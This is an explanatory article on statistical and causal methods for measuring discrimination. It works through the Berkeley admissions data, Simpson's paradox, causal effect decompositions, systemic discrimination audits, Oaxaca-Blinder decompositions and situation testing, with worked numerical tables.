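The dataset has 560 male applicants to department B, of whom 353 were admitted and 207 rejected, but some copies of this table list 520, with 60% admitted. Only 560 fits the total of 2,691 men in R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, the dataset's official description. Men's overall admission rate was 1.47 times women's, but the description contains the incorrect claim, based on an odds ratio of 1.83, that men were almost twice as likely to be admitted.

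Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants. The other women applied to departments that admitted between 6% and 35%. This is why the women's overall admission rate is low, even though women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In its strict form, a difference between two groups points one way in the combined data and the other way in every subgroup. The Berkeley figures don't fully meet that definition, since women did slightly worse than men in departments C and E. But the overall difference does change direction when the rates are adjusted to give both sexes the same mix of departments. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998), a textbook excerpt with the same title as the original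 article, gives adjusted admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of this four-point difference comes from department A, the only one of the six where the difference is statistically significant.

Bickel and colleagues calculated how many women each department would have admitted at its own overall rate, then added up the results for the whole campus. They expected 1,433 women to be admitted and found 1,493, a surplus of 60. The same calculation for the four previous years gave differences ranging from 4 too few to 25 too many, none of them significant. They concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women applicants, and that the admissions committees seemed "quite fair on the whole".

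When they combined five years of data, they still found that two of 94 units had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, one by 29%. They thought one of the two shortfalls probably came from a drive to recruit minority students, most of whom were men.

### What department choice leaves unexplained

Comparing the admission rates of men and women within departments is informative only if they were equally qualified. Bickel and colleagues stated this as an assumption because checking grades and test scores for so many applicants was impractical. Suppose a department admits half the men and half the women who apply, but the women are stronger on average because only the most determined women apply in that field. Equal admission rates would then suggest that the department held women to a higher standard. If the women were weaker on average, equal rates could mean that it favoured them.

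A hidden factor may also influence both which department people apply to and whether they get in. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) points out that most later discussions in the fairness literature assume there is no such factor. If there is one, comparing applicants within departments can give the wrong answer about the effect of sex.

The figures also don't show why women applied to the crowded departments. Bickel and colleagues blamed earlier stages of education, writing that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards such fields. As evidence, they noted that departments requiring more mathematics tended to admit a larger share of their applicants, and that fewer women had the preparation to apply there. This is plausible, but the admissions data cannot rule out that some departments discouraged women from applying, for example through a reputation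 for treating female students badly. If so, the university would have caused part of what looks like the applicants' choice.

In a causal diagram, department choice is a mediator between sex and admission. Kilbertus and colleagues use Berkeley to illustrate a resolving variable, which is a mediator accepted as a legitimate reason for different outcomes. If one accepts department choice as such a reason, only the direct effect of sex on admission remains to be justified, but whether to accept it can't be determined from the data.

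### When the gap is a causal effect

The plain risk difference has a good defence because it is a causal quantity under certain conditions. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) shows that it equals the total causal effect of group membership if nothing in the causal diagram influences group membership and the hidden influences on the different variables are independent of each other. The total effect is how much the rejection rate would change if an intervention moved everyone from the comparison group to the protected group, and qualifications and everything else that depends on group changed as a result.

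The reasoning is short. If no arrows point into group, an intervention on it has none to delete, so for each group g:

P(rejected | do(group = g)) = P(rejected | group = g)

The joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. Intervening to set group to g removes the factor for group. Looking only at members of group g means dividing by P(group = g), which is the same factor if group has no causes. The outcome rate under the intervention then equals the observed rate in group g, so the risk difference equals the total effect of group on the outcome. Because this holds for each group's rate separately, the risk ratio and odds ratio are also causal comparisons under the same conditions.

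If the two workplaces meet these conditions, being a woman raises the risk of rejection by 20 percentage points at both. Sex affects the decision directly at the first workplace and through qualification at the second. The risk difference correctly measures the total effect, which is the same at both, but it doesn't show whether that effect is direct or runs through qualification. The total effect could also be zero because a direct and an indirect effect cancel.

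The risk difference can be read as a causal effect only if there is no confounding. Suppose the second workplace's applicants are grouped by ethnicity instead of sex, and the employer selects on age, the confounder in the earlier causal diagram, instead of qualification. If 200 majority applicants and only 100 minority applicants are in the age group that the employer prefers, the counts are unchanged and the risk difference is still 0.20. But the total causal effect of ethnicity is zero, because ethnicity does not affect age.

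The condition is easier to defend for sex, because hardly anything else in an application file could cause a person's sex. But the file contains only people who applied. If discouragement keeps all but the strongest women from applying, the women in the file will be stronger on average than the men through selection alone. Comparing the admission rates of the two groups would then understate the effect of sex on admission.

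Zhang and colleagues also treat the total causal effect as discriminatory. They assume this because the total effect is the easiest to interpret and estimate. That is a reasonable basis for a mathematical result, but it does not show that every path is unjust. By their definition, the second employer discriminates just as much as the first.

There is also a moral case for counting the whole gap. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that the Berkeley outcome can be unfair even if the admissions decisions were unbiased, because of what lay behind the choice of department. The same could be true of the second workplace. If fewer women are qualified because the local training college turned women away, those women lose jobs through an earlier injustice, and comparing only equally qualified applicants leaves out that loss.

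This is a strong reason to measure and report the unadjusted gap. However, the argument requires evidence that the difference in qualifications is unjust, which the hiring table does not contain, and it doesn't show that the employer caused the injustice. The employer may still have a responsibility to help repair it, but that claim needs a separate argument.

The remedy also depends on the source of the gap. An order to stop deducting points from women's scores would close the gap at the first workplace but change nothing at the second, where the employer's existing rule would hire 60% of the women if 200 of them were qualified.

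## What one figure hides when several mechanisms act at once

An employer can show a large gap without discriminating directly. The opposite can happen too: a university can hold women to a harsher standard and still admit them at exactly the same rate as men. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women apply to two departments, one easy to get into and one hard:

| Department | Men: applied | Men: admitted | Women: applied | Women: admitted |
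|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 160 (80%) | 500 | 325 (65%) |
| Hard | 600 | 240 (40%) | 300 | 75 (25%) |
| Both | 800 | 400 (50%) | 800 | 400 (50%) |

The overall risk difference is 0, and the risk ratio, odds ratio and selection ratio are all 1. Yet in each department, women's admission rate is 15 percentage points below men's.

The overall rates match because most women applied to the easy department and most men to the hard one. If the departments had admitted women at the same rates as men, they would have admitted 400 and 120 women, or 65% of those who applied. Department choice alone would have put women's overall rate 15 points above men's. The departments cancelled that lead by admitting women at lower rates than men, so 120 fewer women got a place. As at Berkeley, the gaps within departments are evidence of direct discrimination only if the men and women who applied to each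 one were equally qualified.

If both departments remedied the discrimination by admitting women at the men's rates, a 15-point gap in women's favour would appear in the overall rates. The university would then seem, to anyone looking only at those rates, to have begun discriminating against men.

Opposing effects cancel exactly only by coincidence or when someone adjusts the decisions until the overall rates match. Partial cancellation requires neither, and researchers have found it in hospital data. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) compares deaths among minority and majority patients in intensive care in Australia and the United States. The indirect path, through how ill patients were and how they came to be admitted, raised minority patients' risk of death by 2.7% in the Australian data and 1.3% in the American data. The direct path lowered it by 0.5% and 1.0%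 respectively, offsetting most of the indirect harm in the American data. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) compares intensive-care patients by Indigenous status and reports a raw gap near zero despite substantial effects in opposite directions.

These are differences in survival, and no single decision produced them. The "direct" effect in such an analysis also includes every route from group to outcome that the recorded variables do not capture, so the favourable direct effect here does not show that doctors gave minority patients better care.

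### A gap without a causal effect, and effects without a gap

In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) used two simulations, each with 5,000 samples, to test which measures detect which mechanisms. They knew the right answers because they wrote the decision rules themselves.

The first simulation is about a lawsuit over religious discrimination. A company hires every applicant with a higher education and nobody else. In the imagined society, education makes people less religious, so strongly that every applicant with little education is a believer and no applicant with a higher education is. The company therefore hires all the non-believers and none of the believers.

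Total variation, the believers' hiring rate minus the non-believers', is −1. The paper gives this value in its results but incorrectly gives 1 when it introduces the example. A value of 1 would mean that the company hired only believers.

An expert witness then calculates the standard causal measures, and most are about zero, including the total effect (−0.014), the natural direct effect (0.015) and the natural indirect effect (0.02). The three measures that Zhang and Bareinboim propose give 0 for the direct effect, 0 for the indirect effect and −1 for the spurious effect, so the whole gap comes through education. The paper prints −0.33 for one older measure, quantitative input influence, but describes all the older measures as statistically zero. By the paper's proof, this measure should be zero here, so the printed value is probably a mistake.

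Religion has no effect on hiring in this simulation, so the older measures are correctly zero, though they leave the gap unexplained. Zhang and Bareinboim treat the zeros as a failure to detect the mechanism behind the gap, which seems harsh. They also call the remaining path "spurious discrimination" while accepting education as a legitimate reason to hire, and a justified difference is not discrimination in the sense used here.

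A real court would have a harder time than the expert witness, because a company that rejected believers for their religion would produce an identical file.

The paper summarises what each measure can detect:

| Measure | What it looks at | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | The plain gap between the groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total effect | Changing everyone's group | Yes | Yes | No |
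| Effect of treatment on the treated | Changing the group of one group's members | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural indirect effect | Changing only the mediators, as if group had changed | No | Yes | No |
| Natural direct effect | Changing group while mediators stay as they were | Yes | No | No |
| Controlled direct effect | Changing group with other variables fixed at chosen values | Yes | No | No |
| Quantitative input influence | Replacing group with a random value | Yes | No | No |
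| Counterfactual direct effect | The natural direct effect among one group's members | Yes | No | No |
| Counterfactual indirect effect | The natural indirect effect among one group's members | No | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual spurious effect | The gap that would remain if both groups had the same group status | No | No | Yes |

The risk ratio and odds ratio belong with total variation in the first row, since they use the same two rates. Only the last measure isolates the spurious path. It is less new than it appears in the table, because it equals the plain gap minus the causal effect of group on the protected group's own members, both of which are existing quantities. The entry for quantitative input influence holds only if the analyst can see everything that influences the decision. Otherwise, this measure can differ from zero even when group has no connection with the outcome.

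A "yes" means only that a measure can respond to a mechanism, and the measure may still be close to zero when that mechanism is at work. In the second simulation, the direct effect is −0.81, the indirect effect is −0.80 and the spurious effect is 0.009. Total variation is only 0.0088, even though the two large effects have the same sign.

Zhang and Bareinboim give this case only as equations, but the equations reduce to a simple rule. To put it in a story, imagine that each group has its own school. An employer hires 90% of applicants who went to their own group's school and 10% of those who went to the other group's:

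| | Comparison group's school | Protected group's school |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 90% | 10% |
| Protected group | 10% | 90% |

Everyone in the simulation attends their own group's school, so the employer hires 90% of both groups. For someone in the comparison group, changing only their group lowers their chance of being hired from 90% to 10%, a direct effect of −0.8. Changing only their school does the same, so the indirect effect is also −0.8. Changing both moves them to the bottom right cell, where the chance is again 90%.

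The two effects do not add up to the total because group and school interact: the effect of each depends on the value of the other. The interaction is the amount by which the joint change differs from the sum of the separate changes:

0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.6

The total effect is then −0.8 − 0.8 + 1.6 = 0.

Zhang and Bareinboim's own formula has no interaction term. It gets to zero by measuring the indirect effect for the reverse change, from the protected group to the comparison group. Start again with a member of the comparison group. Changing group first takes the chance from 90% to 10%, and changing school afterwards brings it back to 90%, a step of +0.8. Their formula takes this second step backwards, from 90% to 10%, which gives −0.8, and then subtracts it:

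−0.8 − (−0.8) = 0

The minus sign only corrects for the direction of the change. In a linear model without interactions, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, so the parts can be added. Readers should therefore check which change each direct or indirect effect describes before adding them up.

In the simulation, interaction also makes the sign of the controlled direct effect depend on the values at which the analyst fixes the other variables. The paper reports the effect as 0.66, opposite in sign to the natural direct effect, and does not explain why. By the simulation's equations, other values would give about −0.64.

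Zhang and Bareinboim conclude that relying on total variation is "at best, misleading". The simulation proves that a zero gap cannot rule out large effects. But nobody in it attended the other group's school, so the employer's peculiar rule never kept an actual applicant from getting a job. In the admissions example, the admissions rule denied 120 women a place. The simulation is an extreme case, and finding out how often interactions matter in practice requires real data. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) offers statistical tests for interactions between the direct, indirect and spurious paths, and applies them to ten widely used datasets. Where a test finds an interaction, the analyst can report it as a separate part of the gap.

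### Gaps that build up over stages

A measure can also miss discrimination because it covers only one decision. A job application reflects earlier decisions by teachers, referees and previous employers. If some of them discriminated, a later employer can treat equal applications equally and still pass on the disadvantage.

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) adds two quantities to direct discrimination. Systemic discrimination is disadvantage in one decision that results from direct discrimination in other decisions. Total discrimination combines direct and systemic discrimination, and is measured by comparing people who were equally qualified at the start of a series of decisions. The researcher must choose where that series starts.

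They illustrate the choice with an invented example about cancer screening. A nurse records each patient's medical history, and a doctor uses the file to decide whether to recommend screening. Three economists study the doctor's recommendations:

- The first gives the doctor identical files for black and white patients, and finds that white patients are somewhat less likely to get a recommendation.
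- The second has patients tell identical histories to the nurse and the doctor, and finds that black patients are slightly less likely to get one.
- The third compares patients who have the same cancer status, and finds that black patients are much less likely to get one.

The nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious terms. The doctor suspects this and partly corrects for it, and the first economist sees this correction as bias against white patients. The third economist's figure also reflects that black patients know less about cancer in their families, because their relatives had less contact with doctors. None of the three economists made an error, but their answers differ in direction because they started the comparison at different points.

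To measure such effects, Bohren and colleagues propose an "iterated audit", which tests for direct discrimination at each stage and then works out how the result of one stage affects the next. In their first experiment, they sent fictitious applications to car-industry firms under distinctively white or black names. Some applicants had no work experience, and others had one previous job. These are the shares that received a callback:

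| | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

A study that used only experienced applicants would report the 4-point gap. But black applicants have more trouble getting a first job, and therefore more trouble gaining the experience that makes the later gap so small.

The inherited disadvantage depends on the number of jobs available and is largest when there are neither very few nor very many. Bohren and colleagues surveyed 107 hiring managers, who said that about 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer. Combined with the callback rates, this means that each application has a 14% chance of leading to an offer for a white applicant and a 7% chance for a black applicant. If applications succeed or fail independently, 70% of white applicants and 45% of black applicants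 would get a first job after eight applications. After forty, nearly everyone would have one, and the difference would shrink to about five points.

In the study's median area, which had eight openings, Bohren and colleagues found that direct discrimination in the second round was about half of total discrimination, so the usual measure would leave out the other half.

That share is a rough estimate, because the evidence that experience narrows the gap is only marginally significant and the offer rates come from managers' reports, not actual offers. It also applies to an unusual industry. The experiment studied car firms because earlier research had found the largest racial gap in callbacks there. The managers reported little racial difference in how often a callback leads to an offer, but *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination*, a review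 of 12 field experiments that followed applicants through to job offers, found additional discrimination after the callback. If that also holds for car firms, the experiment understates how many black applicants miss out on a first job.

The second experiment looked at recommendation letters for jobs in science and engineering. Bohren and colleagues gave a language model identical CVs under male and female names and had it write the letters. The letters differed in ways that earlier studies had found in letters by people. One man had "independently spearheaded" projects, for example, while a woman had "reliably developed and maintained" software. The researchers then put together three sets of applications:

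- **Set A:** male names, with letters written for men.
- **Set B:** female names, with the same letters as set A except for names and pronouns.
- **Set C:** female names, with letters written for women.

In the experiment, 296 hiring managers rated the candidates' chances of going forward and stated the hourly wage they would expect to pay. Comparing A with B gives direct discrimination, comparing B with C gives the systemic part, and comparing A with C gives the total. The total disadvantage for women was 28.6% of a standard deviation in hiring chances and 31.4% in wages. The systemic part was 26.6% and 42.7%, respectively.

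For wages, the systemic part is larger than the total. Subtracting it from the total leaves a direct effect of about 11% of a standard deviation in women's favour, which partly hid the harm done by the letters. This direct effect was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. But the experiment is good evidence that a test which swaps only the name can find almost nothing even when the letters put women at a disadvantage. It is weaker evidence of how large that disadvantage is in ordinary hiring, because a language model wrote the letters and the managers were rating fictitious candidates.

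The letters' effect would also have been hard to detect by statistical adjustment. When Bohren and colleagues controlled for how much each letter used language about ability, leadership and similar qualities, almost all of the total gap remained. The managers were reacting to something outside the categories that researchers usually count.

Other researchers have since applied the same framework outside hiring. According to an earlier draft by Bohren and colleagues, in one study systemic discrimination accounts for 75% of a racial disparity in home values linked to pollution, and in another it accounts for 67% of an income gap between foreign-born and US-born academics. Such shares are comparable only if the researchers made similar choices about which earlier decisions to include.

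### Gaps that vanish in an average

Even within a single decision, a measure for one protected characteristic can hide what happens to people who have two. Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki (2023), in *Dissecting Causal Biases*, describe an employer whose hiring rates are nearly equal for men and women and for liberals and conservatives, but who discriminates against liberal women. With 1,000 applicants, the numbers hired could look like this:

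| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 310 of 640 (48%) | 90 of 160 (56%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Liberals | 90 of 160 (56%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The risk difference is zero for both sex and political belief, but liberal women get jobs at half the average rate. The gap between them and conservative men is too large to attribute to chance (z is about 3.3).

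Being liberal raises a man's chance of a job by 8 percentage points and lowers a woman's by 31. Men make up 80% of both political groups, so the average effect is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 31, which is zero apart from rounding. The 39-point difference between the two effects is an interaction, calculated like the one between group and school. Binkytė and colleagues show that when the two characteristics are unrelated and there is no confounding, the overall gap for one of them equals its gap among people without the other disadvantage, plus the interaction times the share of people with that other disadvantage. The smaller the doubly disadvantaged group, the less its treatment affects the overall figure.

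Averages across employers can hide gaps in the same way. Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies for *Systemic Discrimination among Large US Employers*. They found no significant average gap between men and women, but the gap varied from company to company.

An analyst could check every combination of characteristics, but the groups soon become too small. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, more than there are applicants in this file. Checking many groups also raises the risk of a chance finding, as at Berkeley. It therefore helps to choose the combinations before looking at the results, and to test any surprising gap on new decisions.

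## Adjusting the gap for legitimate differences

Splitting a dataset into smaller groups can reveal a gap that the overall figures hide. It can also show how much of a visible gap comes from a variable accepted as legitimate, such as department choice at Berkeley.

The methods for doing this range from simple tables to statistical models of group membership. They all follow a principle that Žliobaitė describes in the survey of discrimination measures, which is to find people with similar qualifications and then compare the groups among them. Each method treats whatever gap remains after accounting for the recorded variables as discrimination. This is a strong assumption, because the remaining gap may come from a variable missing from the data, and a recorded variable may itself be a product of discrimination.

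### The unexplained difference

A stratum is a set of people with the same value of an explanatory variable, such as everyone who applied to medicine. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), use strata to divide a gap into an explained and an unexplained part. Their method needs only each person's group, stratum and outcome. They illustrate it with an invented university:

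| Programme | Women: applied | Women: admitted | Men: applied | Men: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 120 (15%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
| Computer science | 200 | 70 (35%) | 800 | 360 (45%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 1,000 | 410 (41%) |

The overall gap is 22 percentage points. Some of it arises because most women applied to medicine, which is harder to get into. To find that part, suppose that each programme i admitted men and women at a common rate r*ᵢ. The gap would then be:

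explained part = Σ (share of men who chose i − share of women who chose i) × r*ᵢ

The unexplained difference is the actual gap minus this amount.

Žliobaitė and colleagues set the common rate for each programme to the average of the men's and women's rates, which is 20% in medicine and 40% in computer science. At those rates, the university would admit 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36% of the men and 24% of the women. The explained part of the gap is therefore 12 points, and the remaining 10 points are unexplained, the same as the gap within each programme.

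The average follows from their model of how people discriminate. A decision-maker scores each applicant on merit, adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women, and admits everyone above a threshold. This changes the outcome only for applicants near the threshold. If the men and women in a programme are equally able, the bonus raises the men's admission rate by about as much as the penalty lowers the women's, so the fair rate is halfway between the two observed rates.

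A more obvious choice, each programme's actual admission rate (17% for medicine and 43% for computer science), would understate the discrimination. Medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women, whom the university penalises. Using the actual rates would raise the explained part to 15.6 points and cut the unexplained difference to 6.4 by attributing some of the discrimination to medicine's high standards. Žliobaitė and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to match those rates would engage in a kind of redlining based on programme instead of neighbourhood.

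Averaging would require medicine to admit 200 people instead of 170, and computer science 400 instead of 430, which may be impossible if places are limited. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept that a fixed number of places is often more realistic for universities and jobs, while a fixed threshold suits loans and salaries. The average is also wrong if the only bias is a penalty for women, because the men's rates would then be the fair ones.

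They tested the measure on 10,000 simulated men and 10,000 simulated women with random test scores from 1 to 100. Men got five extra points and women lost five. By the rules of the simulation, the raw gap is close to 30 percentage points when nearly all women choose medicine and nearly all men choose computer science. With the opposite choices, it is about 10 percentage points in women's favour, even though both programmes still discriminate against them. The unexplained difference is 10 percentage points throughout. The simulation clearly shows why the adjustment is useful, but it does not test the case for averaging, because the gap is the same size in both programmes and using either the men's or the women's rates would give the same result.

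### Removing too much

Žliobaitė and colleagues developed the measure because earlier methods for making algorithms fair aimed to remove the whole gap. Suppose the invented university treats everyone equally and admits 20% of applicants to medicine and 40% to computer science. It still admits 36% of men and 24% of women, because a larger share of women apply to medicine. To bring both groups to 30%, it could admit 26% of female and 14% of male applicants to medicine, and 46% of female and 34% of male applicants to computer science. Each programme would then favour women by 12 percentage points, which Žliobaitė and colleagues call reverse discrimination.

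They found the same effect when they applied two existing methods to real data. The methods alter an algorithm's training data until both groups have the same rate of favourable outcomes. In the Adult census data, where the favourable outcome is a high income, this removed the overall gap between men and women but left men worse off than women with the same marital status. The same happened to a lesser extent among people of the same age and people who worked the same hours, and also in a Dutch census among people with the same level of education.

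Whether this is reverse discrimination depends on whether the explanatory variable justifies the gap. Working hours are a plausible justification, since women in the Adult data worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. The "relationship" column explains much more of the gap, but its values include "husband" and "wife", so it largely duplicates sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice of variables to the law or to experts in the field. So do Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013) in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, who give education as an example of an acceptable explanation.

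### Regression with a group coefficient

Strata become too small when there are many explanatory variables, and a variable such as age has to be cut into bands first. Regression avoids both problems by fitting one equation to the whole file:

outcome = a + g × group + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Here, group is 1 for the protected group and 0 for the comparison group, and the x's are the explanatory variables. The coefficient g estimates the gap between members of the two groups who have the same values of all the x's. If the outcome is 1 for a rejection and 0 otherwise, g is exactly the risk difference when the equation contains no x's, and an adjusted risk difference when it does. In the usual test, as Žliobaitė describes it, the analyst divides g by its standard error and flags discrimination if the result is statistically significant.

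For the invented university, with admission as the outcome, the fitted equation is:

admission rate = 0.45 − 0.10 × woman − 0.20 × medicine

This reproduces all four admission rates in the table, and the coefficient of −0.10 matches the unexplained difference of 10 points. Logistic regression would instead give an adjusted odds ratio, which has the drawback of non-collapsibility.

A single coefficient works well here because the gap is the same in both programmes, but at Berkeley the gap differed between departments. A regression with a separate term for each of the six largest departments averages their gaps, giving more weight to departments with many applicants of both sexes. The average is 1.8 points in women's favour. Department A, where women had their largest lead, received a fifth of the applications but gets only 11% of the weight, because few of its applicants were women.

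### The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition

The regression above also assumes that each qualification counts equally for both groups. But an employer might reward a man's years of experience more than a woman's. The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition allows for this by using separate rates or equations for each group.

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer, published the earliest version in 1955 to break down the difference between two rates, such as the death rates of two populations. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who did not know of Kitagawa's work, published regression versions in 1973 to study pay. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the Oaxaca-Blinder method, for yes-or-no outcomes and categorical explanatory variables. With one explanatory variable, Kitagawa's formula is the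 same as the one Žliobaitė and colleagues used in 2011, including the averaging of the two groups' rates. The formula needs only the rates and shares for each category, so an organisation can publish the data for it without releasing anyone's record.

In the regression version, the analyst fits one equation to the comparison group (C) and another to the protected group (P). With one explanatory variable, whose averages in the two groups are x̄_C and x̄_P, the gap in average outcomes splits as follows:

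gap = b_C(x̄_C − x̄_P) + [(a_C − a_P) + (b_C − b_P)x̄_P]

The first term is the explained part, which is the difference in characteristics valued at the comparison group's rate. The part in square brackets is unexplained, and measures how much the protected group's average outcome would change if the comparison group's equation applied to its members. Oaxaca interpreted this part as discrimination.

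This version takes the comparison group as the reference. The analyst could just as well use the protected group's equation:

gap = b_P(x̄_C − x̄_P) + [(a_C − a_P) + (b_C − b_P)x̄_C]

Both versions add up to the same gap, but they can divide it very differently. In the six Berkeley departments, men's admission rate was 14.2 points higher than women's. Adjusting for department gives these results, where a negative number means a gap in women's favour:

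| Method | Explained by department | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Men's rates as the reference | 14.3 | −0.1 |
| Regression with a group coefficient | 16.0 | −1.8 |
| Average of men's and women's rates | 17.8 | −3.6 |
| Women's rates as the reference | 21.3 | −7.1 |

If the departments had admitted women at the men's rates, they would have admitted almost exactly as many women as they did. But if they had admitted men at the women's rates, men's overall admission rate would have risen from 44.5% to 51.6%. Most of the difference comes from department A, where 31% of the men but only 6% of the women applied. After adjusting for department, none of the four methods shows an overall gap against women, and only some show a notable advantage for women.

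*Wage gap between men and women in Tunisia* (2015) links the choice of reference wages to the kind of discrimination the analyst assumes. If employers underpay women, men's wages show what everyone would earn without discrimination, but if employers overpay men out of favouritism, women's wages do. Averaging the two assumes some of each. This framing is helpful, but wage data alone will rarely show which assumption is true.

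The choice of reference group can change the direction of a result. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, studied intensive-care patients whose heart rates were moderately high on admission. Men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of this gap. With men as the reference, the same differences accounted for −0.7 points, as if men had arrived in slightly better condition. The sign changed because some measurements, including heart rate, were associated with higher mortality among women but lower mortality among men.

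The figure of −0.7 is not statistically significant, so the contradiction is weaker than it looks. Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, the explained or unexplained part changed sign in 27 of them, but the change was significant at the 5% level in only two. Such reversals were also rare in their analysis of US labour data.

More flexible models don't solve the problem. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-Attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* points out that the standard decomposition assumes a linear relationship between characteristics and outcomes, which may be wrong. But when Quintero and colleagues replaced linear regression with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, signs changed in 76 of the 139 subsets, and 19 of these changes were significant. They recommend always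 reporting the results for both reference groups. Averaging the two results would hide the disagreement.

### Situation testing from records

The measures so far describe a whole dataset, but someone who complains of discrimination wants to know about a single decision. In 2011, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini proposed a way to investigate such cases by adapting situation testing, in which investigators send out pairs of testers who differ only in group membership. Their method looks for comparable people in existing records instead.

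The method needs a file of decisions, a way to measure how similar two people are, a number of neighbours k, and a threshold t. It then works like this:

1. Take a protected applicant who got a rejection.
2. Calculate how far every other applicant is from this person on the legitimate characteristics, leaving out group and outcome.
3. Find the k nearest members of the protected group and the k nearest members of the comparison group.
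4. Subtract the rejection rate of the comparison neighbours from that of the protected neighbours.
5. Flag the case if the difference is at least t.

Suppose k is 15 and t is 0.10. If the employer rejected 12 of the 15 women most similar to an applicant but only 6 of the 15 most similar men, the difference is 0.40, which exceeds t, so the case deserves a closer look. Repeating the steps for every rejected woman gives a list of possible victims, and the share of all rejected women who are on the list serves as a measure for the whole file.

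The neighbours need to come from both groups. Žliobaitė discusses a related measure, consistency, which compares each person with their nearest neighbours regardless of group. Under redlining, people from the same neighbourhood get the same decision, so consistency can be perfect even if the bank has rejected every black applicant.

The results also depend on how the analyst measures distance. The analyst has to decide, for example, how much weight to give a year of experience relative to a certificate. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns such weights from the data.

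Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, tried the method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants. The bank in their simulation approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times the account balance exceeds $225,000. It ignores sex, but the simulation gives women lower salaries and balances to represent past barriers to well-paid work. The bank approves about 39% of the women and 61% of the men. (The paper gives 13.5% and 40%, but these are shares of all applicants, since they add up to the overall approval rate of 53.5%.)

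With k = 15 and a threshold of zero, situation testing flagged 55 of the 1,712 women, and 44 of these cases were statistically significant. Yet the bank did not treat any of these women differently because of their sex. The flagged women were close to the cut-off, and their nearest male neighbours earned slightly more than their nearest female neighbours (about $96,200 compared with $94,400), which was often enough to put the men on the other side of it. With k = 250, the neighbours were less similar and the number of flagged women rose to 204. A higher threshold would shorten the list, but probably not by much at k = 15, because the rejection rates of the two sets of neighbours differed by 44 percentage points on average. A flagged case therefore justifies further investigation but does not establish direct discrimination.

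Alvarez and Ruggieri object that comparing a woman with men who earn the same salary ignores that she would have earned more as a man. They instead use a causal model to estimate the salary and balance she would have had as a man, and compare her with men who have similar salaries and balances to those estimates. In their example, they compare a woman who has a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048 to men with salaries of about $50,796 and balances of about $13,852.

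This version flagged 288 women at k = 15, including all 55 from before. It also counts the disadvantage women had before they approached the bank, so the increase does not mean that the original method missed 233 cases of the same kind. The new comparison requires a correct causal model, which Alvarez and Ruggieri had only because they wrote the simulation.

### Propensity weighting and the causal risk difference

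Even close neighbours are not identical, as the women near the bank's cut-off show. Qureshi and colleagues try to correct for the remaining differences with the propensity score, which is the probability that someone with characteristics x belongs to the protected group:

e(x) = P(protected | x)

The analyst estimates the propensity score with a logistic regression that predicts group from the other variables. Qureshi and colleagues recommend variables strongly correlated with both group and decision, but leave out any that are almost a substitute for group. An expert in the field makes the final selection.

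Each member of the comparison group then gets the weight:

w = e / (1 − e)

If a man has a propensity score of 0.8, there are four women for every man with his characteristics, so he counts four times. A man with a score of 0.5 counts once. If the scores are accurate, the weighted men have the same mix of recorded characteristics as the women. The causal risk difference is:

RDᶜ = p1 − p2ᶜ

Here, p1 is the protected neighbours' rate of unfavourable outcomes as before, and p2ᶜ is the comparison neighbours' rate after weighting.

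Qureshi and colleagues illustrate this with a woman on a low income, which is the unfavourable outcome. Her 15 nearest neighbours are seven women, four of whom have low incomes, and eight men, three of whom do. The plain risk difference is 4/7 − 3/8 = 0.196. Suppose the three low-income men each have a weight of 1. The result then depends on the propensity scores of the five men with high incomes:

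| Score of the high-income men | Weight of each | Men's weighted low-income rate | RDᶜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0.196 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3/23 = 0.130 | 0.441 |
| 0 | 0 | 3/3 = 1 | −0.429 |

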